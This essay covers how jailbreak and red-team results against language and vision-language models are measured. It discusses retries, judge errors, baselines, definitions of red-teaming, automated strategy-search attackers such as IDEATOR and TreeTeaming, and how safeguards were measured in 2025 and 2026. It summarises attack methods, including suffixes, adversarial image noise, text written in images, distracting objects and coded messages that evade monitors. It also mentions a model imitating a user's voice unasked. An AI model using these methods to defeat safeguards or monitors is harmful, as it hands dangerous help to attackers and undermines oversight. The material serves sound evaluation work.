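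A success rate also depends on how the tester combines results from several suffixes. Suppose a tester tries three suffixes on four requests. Suffix A works on requests 1 and 2, suffix B on request 3, and suffix C on request 2, while none works on request 4. The average suffix succeeds on 33% of requests, the best one on 50%, and at least one of the three works on 75%. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using "Top-1" for both the second and third rates.

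The choice of requests can undermine a comparison too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a study by Junjie Chu and five co-authors. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

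### Why extra tries help some attacks more than others

The average chance of success on one try is not enough to predict the result of many tries. Suppose each of 100 requests has a 1% chance per try. After 50 tries, an attacker would expect to succeed on about 39 of them. Now suppose that ten requests have a 10% chance and the other 90 have none. The average is still 1%, but the attacker would succeed on only about ten.

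Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they repeated the sampling experiment at each setting with 100 requests and 49 replies per request. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random, left the success rate for a single reply on Llama-2-13B-Chat near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose much more. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to a small chance, which repeated tries can turn into at least one success.

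*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for different numbers of tries. Its attack, LIAR, uses the small language model GPT-2 to write many readable suffixes. Averaged over six target models, LIAR succeeded on 32.7% of requests with one try, 60.0% with ten and 79.5% with 100. If every request had the same 32.7% chance on every try, ten tries would have reached 98%, so some combinations of request and model were clearly much harder than others.

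Beetham and colleagues compare LIAR's success rate after 100 tries with GCG's 86.4% after one. They justify this by noting that LIAR can generate 100 suffixes in under 15 seconds, while GCG takes about 15 minutes to find one. The comparison makes sense for an attacker whose main constraint is computing suffixes, but less so if the provider limits queries, as they acknowledge.

Extra tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, an attack that randomly altered the request's text did worse than a method called ADV-LLM on the first try, but had overtaken it by the 15th. Feng and colleagues model the chances for individual requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For large N, this gives:

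success rate after N tries ≈ 1 − C × N⁻ᵃ

C and a are constants estimated from the data. A small value of a means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so extra tries help slowly. A tester who has already made n tries per request can estimate the rate for a larger number, N:

rate after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n/N)ᵃ

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests after 100 tries, and a is 0.3. Ten times as many tries would roughly halve the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded, from 40% to 20%, so the predicted success rate after 1,000 tries is about 80%. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries to predict the results of 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. These predictions include any successes the judge recorded falsely.

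More tries do not make up for every weakness in an attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent Claude models a suffix they had found on GPT-4, together with the standard template, which they put in either the user's message or the system prompt.

| Model | Template in | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | User's message | 2% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude 2.0 | System prompt | 90% | 98% | 100% |
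| Claude 3 Haiku | User's message | 4% | 30% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | System prompt | 68% | 90% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Either | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Haiku, moving the template helped the attack more than 99 additional tries did. A report should therefore state where the prompt was placed as well as what it does. On Claude 3 Opus, neither change had any effect.

### Resampling as a baseline

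The simplest control for repeated tries is to send the plain request as often as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of the 160 plain requests from Chu and co-authors' study, using Llama-2-7B-Chat at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and co-authors' study, Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, had scored 88%, give or take 4 points, with about 50 tries. Most of the others scored below 60% on this model.

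The two rates come from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most replies, but they did not check, so they do not treat the 5-point gap as a measure of the jailbreak's benefit. Many of the requests were also easy. In the original study, Llama-2-7B-Chat's first reply counted as harmful for 31% of the requests, without any jailbreak. Very random sampling can also produce strange text that a judge may misread as harmful.

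Resampling was a much weaker baseline in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which used a different set of 159 requests and a temperature of 1. The paper's attack randomly changes the request on every try. For VLMs, it puts the request in an image as text and varies the font, size, colour and position. Within 7,200 tries, the attack succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o and 88% of those to Claude 3 Opus.

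As a control, Hughes and colleagues sent a plain image of each request, in white text on black, 500 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a harmful answer to these images. It did when the images were randomly varied, although the paper gives the success rate as 33% in one place and 56% in another. In text tests on three models, 500 varied requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 identical ones. Random variation is therefore a stricter baseline for an image search than repetition, since it shows what an attacker can achieve with many different images and no guidance from a score.

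Hughes and colleagues also sent successful prompts again and got another harmful answer only about 20% of the time. An input that worked once may have worked largely by luck, so researchers should report how often the final image or suffix works on repeated tries.

A jailbreak prompt can replace many tries. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 tries per request to reach a success rate of 74%. When they put many examples of compliance before the request, they needed 274. That is about 22 times fewer, although they describe it as a 28-fold improvement. A report that gives the number of tries but leaves out the prompt can make an attack look far more efficient than it is.

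### How judge errors create a difference

Two equally vulnerable models can receive different scores if the judge makes different mistakes on their replies. Let α be the true rate of harmful replies. The true positive rate, TPR, is another name for the judge's recall. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmful. For one reply per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as:

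measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, both models give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. Yet one model scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. These scores imply that the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies (TPR) and 16% of its harmless ones (FPR), compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. Checking only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

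The jailbreak prompt can itself cause such errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 sometimes copied the template's outline and left the steps empty. GPT-4 gave examples of these replies the highest harmfulness score, and refusal-phrase matching also counted them as successes. This rarely happened with other models.

The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. When an attacker supplied the first words of the model's reply, GPT-4 judged the attack successful on 64% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku and 36% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With refusal-phrase matching, the rates were 24% and 40%.

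False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will record at least one false success for 63% of requests after 100 tries. Beetham and colleagues detected success by looking for keywords, usually in only the first part of each reply. When they extended the replies from 32 to 150 tokens in a test on Vicuna-7B, the success rate after 100 tries fell from 96.2% to 87.5%.

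Once the tester knows the judge's error rates for each model and attack, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

### Correcting a headline rate

Suppose a tester reports that adversarial noise jailbreaks a VLM on 89% of requests. The attack also used a jailbreak prompt and made ten tries at each of 100 requests, and a request counted as a success if a judge marked at least one reply as harmful. A second tester runs the full design and has people check a sample of the judge's decisions. The judge correctly marks 90% of harmful replies in every condition. It wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful in most conditions, but 6% with optimised noise, which produces more nonsensical replies.

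In the invented results below, some requests in each condition have a 50% chance of getting a harmful reply on each try, and the rest have no chance.

| Prompt | Image | Requests with any of 10 replies marked | All replies marked | Harmful replies after correcting for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 20% | 2.9% | 1% |
| No | Clean | 20% | 2.9% | 1% |
| No | Random noise | 20% | 2.9% | 1% |
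| No | Optimised noise | 50% | 9.4% | 4% |
| Yes | None | 67% | 28.4% | 30% |
| Yes | Clean | 51% | 19.6% | 20% |
| Yes | Random noise | 59% | 24.0% | 25% |
| Yes | Optimised noise | 89% | 39.6% | 40% |

The tester first removes the effect of the retries by counting every reply, which lowers the rate from 89% to 39.6%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives (0.396 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06), or 40%. The correction is small because the judge's false positives nearly balance the harmful replies it misses. The tester then subtracts the 25% rate for the prompt with random noise. The search for better noise added the remaining 15 points to the chance that a single reply is harmful.

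Without the jailbreak prompt, the search added only 3 percentage points. The prompt with no image produced harmful replies 30% of the time, and adding the optimised image raised this to 40%.

The rate after ten tries is still useful because a real attacker can try again, but it needs its own correction. In this example, 80 requests can produce a harmful reply with the prompt and optimised noise, and nearly all of them do so within ten tries. The true ten-try rate is therefore about 80%, not 89%. With random noise it is about 50%, so the search adds about 30 percentage points for an attacker who tries ten times.

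The fourth row shows how misleading retries and judge errors can be together. Half the requests have at least one reply marked as harmful, although only 4% of the replies are actually harmful. That 4% is also uncertain. If the tester estimated the 6% false positive rate from 100 harmless replies, its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 12%. The corrected rate would be about 7% if the false positive rate were 3%. It would fall below zero if the false positive rate were 12%, in which case the judge's mistakes could account for every recorded success.

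## Deciding whether suppressed refusals count as red-teaming

Many papers use "red-teaming" for any search for inputs that stop a model from refusing, but a customer may take the word to mean that someone has examined the whole product. Most published definitions cover this kind of search, though they differ on what else the tester has to show.

### What the definitions require

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the formal use of "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, which gave the name to people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security later adopted the term for exercises in which testers imitate an attacker. The term has a looser meaning in AI. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) summarises a workshop run by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Participants generally agreed that red-teaming uses adversarial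 methods, but said that the field had no best practices.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines artificial intelligence red-teaming broadly, as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Developers often take part, but they do not have to. A search for noise that stops refusals fits this definition if the tester planned it and if failing to refuse counts as a flaw. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same wording and gave examples of flaws, including harmful outputs and risks from misuse.

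*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines red-teaming as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". Read literally, this excludes a developer's attack on its own model but includes the same attack by an outside researcher.

OpenAI's account covers refusal attacks most directly. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four goals: finding new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding expert knowledge and getting an independent assessment. The paper describes stress-testing as looking for inputs that get past a model or system's safeguards, and it lists refusals among a model's safeguards. In an early example, testers found indirect visual descriptions that got past the DALL-E image generator's defences against sexual content, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

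*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems. For each finding, Microsoft's red team records the system, the person it is imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. A report that shows only a missing refusal identifies a weakness but no impact. Even so, one of the team's five case studies is a simple jailbreak of a VLM through its API, using harmful instructions written on an image. The team recorded the impact as generating illegal content, so it counted the suppressed refusal together with the answer that followed.

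Researchers use "red-teaming" for almost any adversarial test. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites a definition in which participants interact with a language model to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues use "red teaming" for jailbreaking in general. Feffer and colleagues included jailbreak papers in their survey because the techniques seemed similar in spirit to those of red teams. They later write that the researchers all described their work as red-teaming, but the survey's search terms included "jailbreak", so it cannot show how many used the word "red-teaming" themselves.

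| Source | Does a suppressed refusal count? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes | The test is structured, and failing to refuse is a flaw |
| CISA | Yes | Someone other than the developer evaluates the system |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Yes, as a stress test | The tested version includes the safeguard in question |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Only as part of a finding | The tester links the weakness to a realistic user and a harmful result |
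| *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* | Yes | The missing refusal is itself incorrect, or the reply is harmful |

None of these definitions excludes refusal attacks altogether. They differ mainly on whether a missing refusal is itself a failure or only a step towards one.

### Whether red-teaming is security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that when companies or governments offer red-teaming as an answer to every risk, it comes close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them. They studied six public exercises, mostly run by AI companies on models from 2023 or earlier. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half published examples of what the testers found, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

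Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their six cases, chosen from public reports, cannot show what companies did in private. They also found that red-teaming uncovered problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object mainly to what people conclude from the tests. A paper that reports breaking a model's refusals does not reassure anyone, so it is not theatre in this sense. A developer would come closer to theatre if it ran one suffix search, found few failures and announced that it had red-teamed its product.

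Of the survey's 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about whether the output is harmful, and 19 dealt only with outputs nearly everyone would consider harmful, such as leaked private data. The imbalance was greater among the 14 papers that used an algorithm to search for attacks, 12 of which dealt only with dissentive risks.

Researchers sometimes choose such requests deliberately. Feffer and colleagues give the example of a stock question about explosives that a reader could partly answer from Wikipedia. Developers say their models should refuse it, so an answer shows that the safeguard is brittle even if nobody finds the answer alarming.

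### The case for counting it

Developers protect real products partly through refusals. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute lists training a model to refuse among the most common safeguards against misuse. If a developer relies on refusals, an input that suppresses them exposes a fault worth reporting, even when another safeguard stops the answer from reaching the user.

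A single success is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, though the tester still has to repeat it and have people read the replies. CSET points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can never guarantee that there are none.

But showing that such an input exists may not tell us anything new. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a long enough prompt can make a model produce any reply that has a probability above zero. If nearly every model can fail, it is more useful to know how much time, money and access a failure takes. A model whose refusals fail after a search of 200 queries is much less protected than one whose refusals fail only after 200,000.

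Automated search can also find inputs that people would never write. Nobody can draw effective adversarial noise by hand, and human testers fall into habits. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

However, simple inputs can be at least as dangerous as those that only a search can find. In Microsoft's red-teaming operations, simple techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods and sometimes better. The VLM in its case study usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same instructions appeared on an image. A tester who spends weeks optimising noise without trying readable text may therefore miss a more dangerous input.

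### Objections and replies

Refusal searches usually take their harmful requests from an existing list, so they cannot reveal a harm that nobody has thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarking partly because benchmarks measure known harms, while their team also looks for new ones. For example, the team connected a language model to speech tools to test whether the combination could run a persuasive telephone scam.

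A tester can reply that a new way to defeat a known safeguard is also a discovery. Ahmad and colleagues treat finding new risks and stress-testing safeguards as separate goals, and a test can serve one without the other. Feffer and colleagues' planning questions also allow for a test that examines one specific vulnerability.

Another objection is that real attackers may lack the necessary access. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial systems do not provide the full access that gradient methods typically need. Many providers also hide output probabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

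Attackers have enough access to open-weight models, but they may have little use for noise there. AISI reports that basic techniques can remove trained refusals from these models with few resources. An attacker who can do that has no reason to search for an image that suppresses refusals.

A tester may still use extra access to find a weakness quickly and then check whether the finished image works with the access a real attacker would have. Without that check, the result applies only to the model on the tester's own hardware.

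Tests of a model alone also leave out the product's other safeguards. A hosted service may scan requests and replies with separate monitoring models and ban suspicious users. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a model may not work on the product built around it. Testing only the model can also miss flaws elsewhere in the product. Refusal tests would not have found the flaw that Microsoft's team discovered in a video-processing service, where an outdated component let a crafted file reach internal resources.

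Even so, testing one safeguard at a time helps a developer decide what to repair. AISI describes how monitoring could fail if an attacker and a capable model communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot decode. The model's own refusals would then matter again. But the tester has to attack the complete product before making a claim about it.

Earlier work on StrongREJECT and the jailbreak tax also showed that an attack can remove a refusal and still leave a vague or wrong answer. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

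This objection does not justify assuming that jailbroken answers are harmless. AISI's own jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Its testers chose and refined those attacks by hand, so the result may not hold for an image made of noise, and anyone testing such an image has to grade the answers.

Finally, a system can cause harm when there is nothing to refuse. Microsoft's team tested how a chatbot responded to users in distress. It also gave an image generator prompts that did not mention gender, created 50 images from each, and recorded the gender of the people shown. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately.

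These cases are a good reason not to equate refusal with safety, a habit that Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers increasingly question. They don't make refusal tests worthless, since no single test covers every harm.

The objections about known requests and accidental harm limit what a refusal test can address. The other objections concern access, the remaining safeguards and how useful the answers are, and a tester can check all three.

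### Searching for a strategy instead of a fixed reply

Searches for noise or a suffix use one strategy throughout, while some newer systems search for a strategy. These newer systems need only the target's text replies, which makes the objection about access much weaker.

Wang, Li and colleagues' *IDEATOR* uses one VLM to attack another. The attacking model writes a text prompt and a description of an image, which an image generator then produces. If the attempt fails, the attacking model analyzes why it failed, based on the target's reply, and revises both the prompt and the description. IDEATOR runs seven separate attacks of up to three rounds each, so it can make up to 21 attempts at a request.

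IDEATOR succeeded on 94% of 100 harmful requests to MiniGPT-4, the 2023 model used in many of the noise experiments, and needed 5.34 queries on average. Human reviewers counted a reply as a success only if its harmful content was relevant and actionable. The success rate was 35% without an attack and 68% with Qi, Henderson and colleagues' universal image, which had to be the same for every request.

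The image-and-text pairs also transferred much better than noise usually does. Wang and colleagues sent the pairs they had made for MiniGPT-4 to three other VLMs:

| Model | No attack | Pairs made for MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7% | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | 12% | 88% |
| Chameleon | 16% | 75% |

A readable scene or story probably affects different models in similar ways.

Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, organise the search as a tree. The branches are general ideas for an attack and the leaves are specific strategies. A language model decides whether to refine an existing strategy or invent a new one, and a second component carries out the strategy with 11 image tools. The program tries each strategy on 50 requests and refines the most successful one that is above this threshold:

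threshold = the larger of 0.4 × (1 − N/15) and 0.1

The program refines a strategy only if its success rate meets a threshold, which falls as the number of strategies grows, up to a maximum of 15. This favours variety early in the search and improvement later. Suppose a strategy succeeds on 25% of its requests. After three strategies the threshold is 32%, so the program looks for a new idea. After nine it is 16%, so the program may refine the old one. It can refine each strategy twice.

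TreeTeaming succeeded on an average of 89.5% of requests across 12 VLMs, including 87.6% on GPT-4o and 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had more chances per request than some of the methods it beat. Fifteen strategies with up to five attempts each would give it up to 75 chances, while five of the older methods ran a fixed input five times.

The judge was a safety classifier that labels replies safe or unsafe, so the rates do not measure whether the replies were helpful. Three of the ten request categories were legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations. These made up 150 of the 500 requests, and many people would not consider answering them harmful.

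TreeTeaming produced an idea that people can describe and reuse, which a search for noise rarely does. Several of its successful attacks distracted the model with a conspicuous harmless object. When Li and colleagues added such an object to the images of an older attack, its success rate on GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 87.5%. A developer can use that idea to create new training examples, but can learn much less from a single adversarial image.

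They also report that their strategies were up to 7.2% more spread out than a collection of published ones. They measured this by converting descriptions of the strategies into vectors and comparing the distances between them. This shows that the descriptions differ, but not that nobody had used the strategies before. IDEATOR and TreeTeaming both start from lists of known harmful requests, so they can find new strategies but do not look for the unfamiliar kinds of harm that Microsoft's team has in mind.

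### How testers measured safeguards in 2025 and 2026

AISI defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on a given model across a range of malicious requests. By December 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested. This is a stronger result than a low refusal rate, because AISI compared the accuracy of the answers with what a similar model without safeguards could provide.

AISI also measured how long an attack took to develop. It tested safeguards against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to attack one system using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to attack the other, which required a new jailbreak. For this comparison, AISI measured how often the models complied, and it warns that compliance may not indicate risk.

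AISI found that robustness varied widely between developers and between types of request, so the roughly 40-fold difference does not mean that all models became 40 times harder to attack. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Capability was a poor guide to robustness, since differences in a science test score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks.

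FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to estimate what an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol survived these tests, but an attacker with a different method or more money might still succeed.

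In November 2026, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that safeguards against chemical misuse fail within one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Ten independent attempts per request would raise these rates to at most about 13% and 44%.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would get the best score. One of the index's five tests checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids much of the problem with disputed requests. But it scores whether a model refuses or complies, not how useful a harmful answer would be. By Microsoft's distinction,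 it is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming.

None of these measures replaces a test of what people can do with the answers. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology procedure, using either leading AI models or the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with the models, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. The study measured how much a model can add to an internet search. To use it as evidence about a jailbreak, a tester would have to show that the attack unlocks help of the same quality.

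### Three claims and the evidence for each

Much of the disagreement about refusal attacks comes from treating three different claims as one.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An attacker with the stated access can suppress the model's refusals | Repeated success on new requests, compared with a clean image and random noise under the same prompt and number of tries |
| The deployed system then gives real help to a plausible attacker | The same attack on the complete product, with realistic access, and expert grading of the answers |
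| The system is unsafe | A stated limit on acceptable risk, and evidence about severity, likelihood and other routes to harm |

The claim about refusals is the narrowest and the easiest to prove. Proving it doesn't require a harmful answer, but people do have to check that the replies aren't refusals in unusual words. A well-controlled result of this kind counts as red-teaming under the NIST definition, and also as a stress test in OpenAI's sense.

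To support the claim about real help, the tester should run an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one, as CSET suggests. If the unguarded model cannot do the task, the guarded one will not be able to do it with its refusals removed. The tester should also compare the answers with what the attacker could find online, and the cost of the attack with that of simpler methods.

Calling a system unsafe also involves judging how much risk is acceptable. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so if one jailbreak were enough to make a system unsafe, the label would apply to them all and wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Feffer and colleagues recommend setting the threshold of acceptable risk before the test. For the gravest harms, that threshold could be so low that a single accurate answer exceeds it. No number of failed attacks would prove that a system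 is safe.

### Applying the claims to a test report

Suppose a security company publishes this finding: "Our red team jailbroke a shopping assistant on 82% of harmful requests with one image. The assistant is unsafe." The assistant is a hosted product built on an open-weight VLM. The company searched for the image on its own copy of the model, with no limit on the noise it could add. It then tried the image once with each of 100 new requests and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a jailbreak.

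A reviewer repeats the test with controls and also runs it on the product itself with every safeguard switched on. People check the refusals, and experts decide which answers give specific, accurate help. All the numbers are invented.

| System | Image | Not refused | Specific and accurate help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Clean | 12 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Model alone | Random noise | 20 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
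| Model alone | Optimised noise | 82 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Complete product | Clean | 8 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Complete product | Random noise | 9 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Complete product | Optimised noise | 14 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

The company has shown that its image suppresses the model's refusals. Optimised noise raised the rate of suppressed refusals by 62 percentage points over random noise, with an approximate 95% interval from 51 to 73. The image also increased the number of answers containing useful help from the model alone from 3 to 15. An unguarded version of the model gave such help on 60 requests, so the attack elicited only a quarter of the help the model could give.

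The company has not shown that the image makes the product give more useful answers. The difference between four useful answers and three could easily be chance. The interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 6 points, so a small effect is still possible. A larger test could settle the question, and so could a search on the product itself, if its interface returns the necessary probabilities.

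The attack does not show that the assistant is unsafe. The results on clean images deserve more attention, because the product gave accurate help with three undisguised harmful requests. An attacker would need no special skill to get those answers. Whether those answers make the assistant unsafe depends on what the requests were and how much harm the help could do.

The company can fairly call its work a red-team test of the model's refusals. It should withdraw the claim about the assistant's safety and report the three unassisted failures separately.

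### What the report must disclose

Feffer and colleagues recommend that every report give at least the resources used, the results measured against goals set in advance, the steps taken to fix the problems, and any other relevant evaluations. For an attack on refusals, the company would need to disclose the following:

1. The claim it set out to test, what it would count as success, and whether it decided this before seeing the results.

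2. The exact model and product versions, the dates of the tests, and which filters, monitoring systems and other safeguards were active.

3. The access it used in the search and in the final test, including weights, token probabilities and fractional pixel values, and which of these a real attacker would have.

4. The noise budget, the image format, the presence or absence of a jailbreak prompt, and the number of tries per request.

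5. The total queries, computing time, staff time and money, including failed searches, and the result of the simplest attack it tried.

6. Where the harmful requests came from, which ones it used in the search, and how many concern disputed harms such as unlicensed financial advice.

7. The results for clean images and random noise, with the number of refusals, unusable replies and helpful answers in each condition.

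8. Who or what judged the answers, how often people agreed with the judge, and how the answers compare with those of an unguarded model and an internet search.

9. Which risks and users it did not test, including people who might come to harm without trying to attack the system.

10. When it told the developer, what the developer changed, and whether the attack still worked afterwards. Feffer and colleagues found that most of the weaknesses researchers reported to developers persisted.

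11. What it has withheld and why. The image and the harmful answers may be too dangerous to publish, but the costs, controls and counts of each type of reply usually are not.
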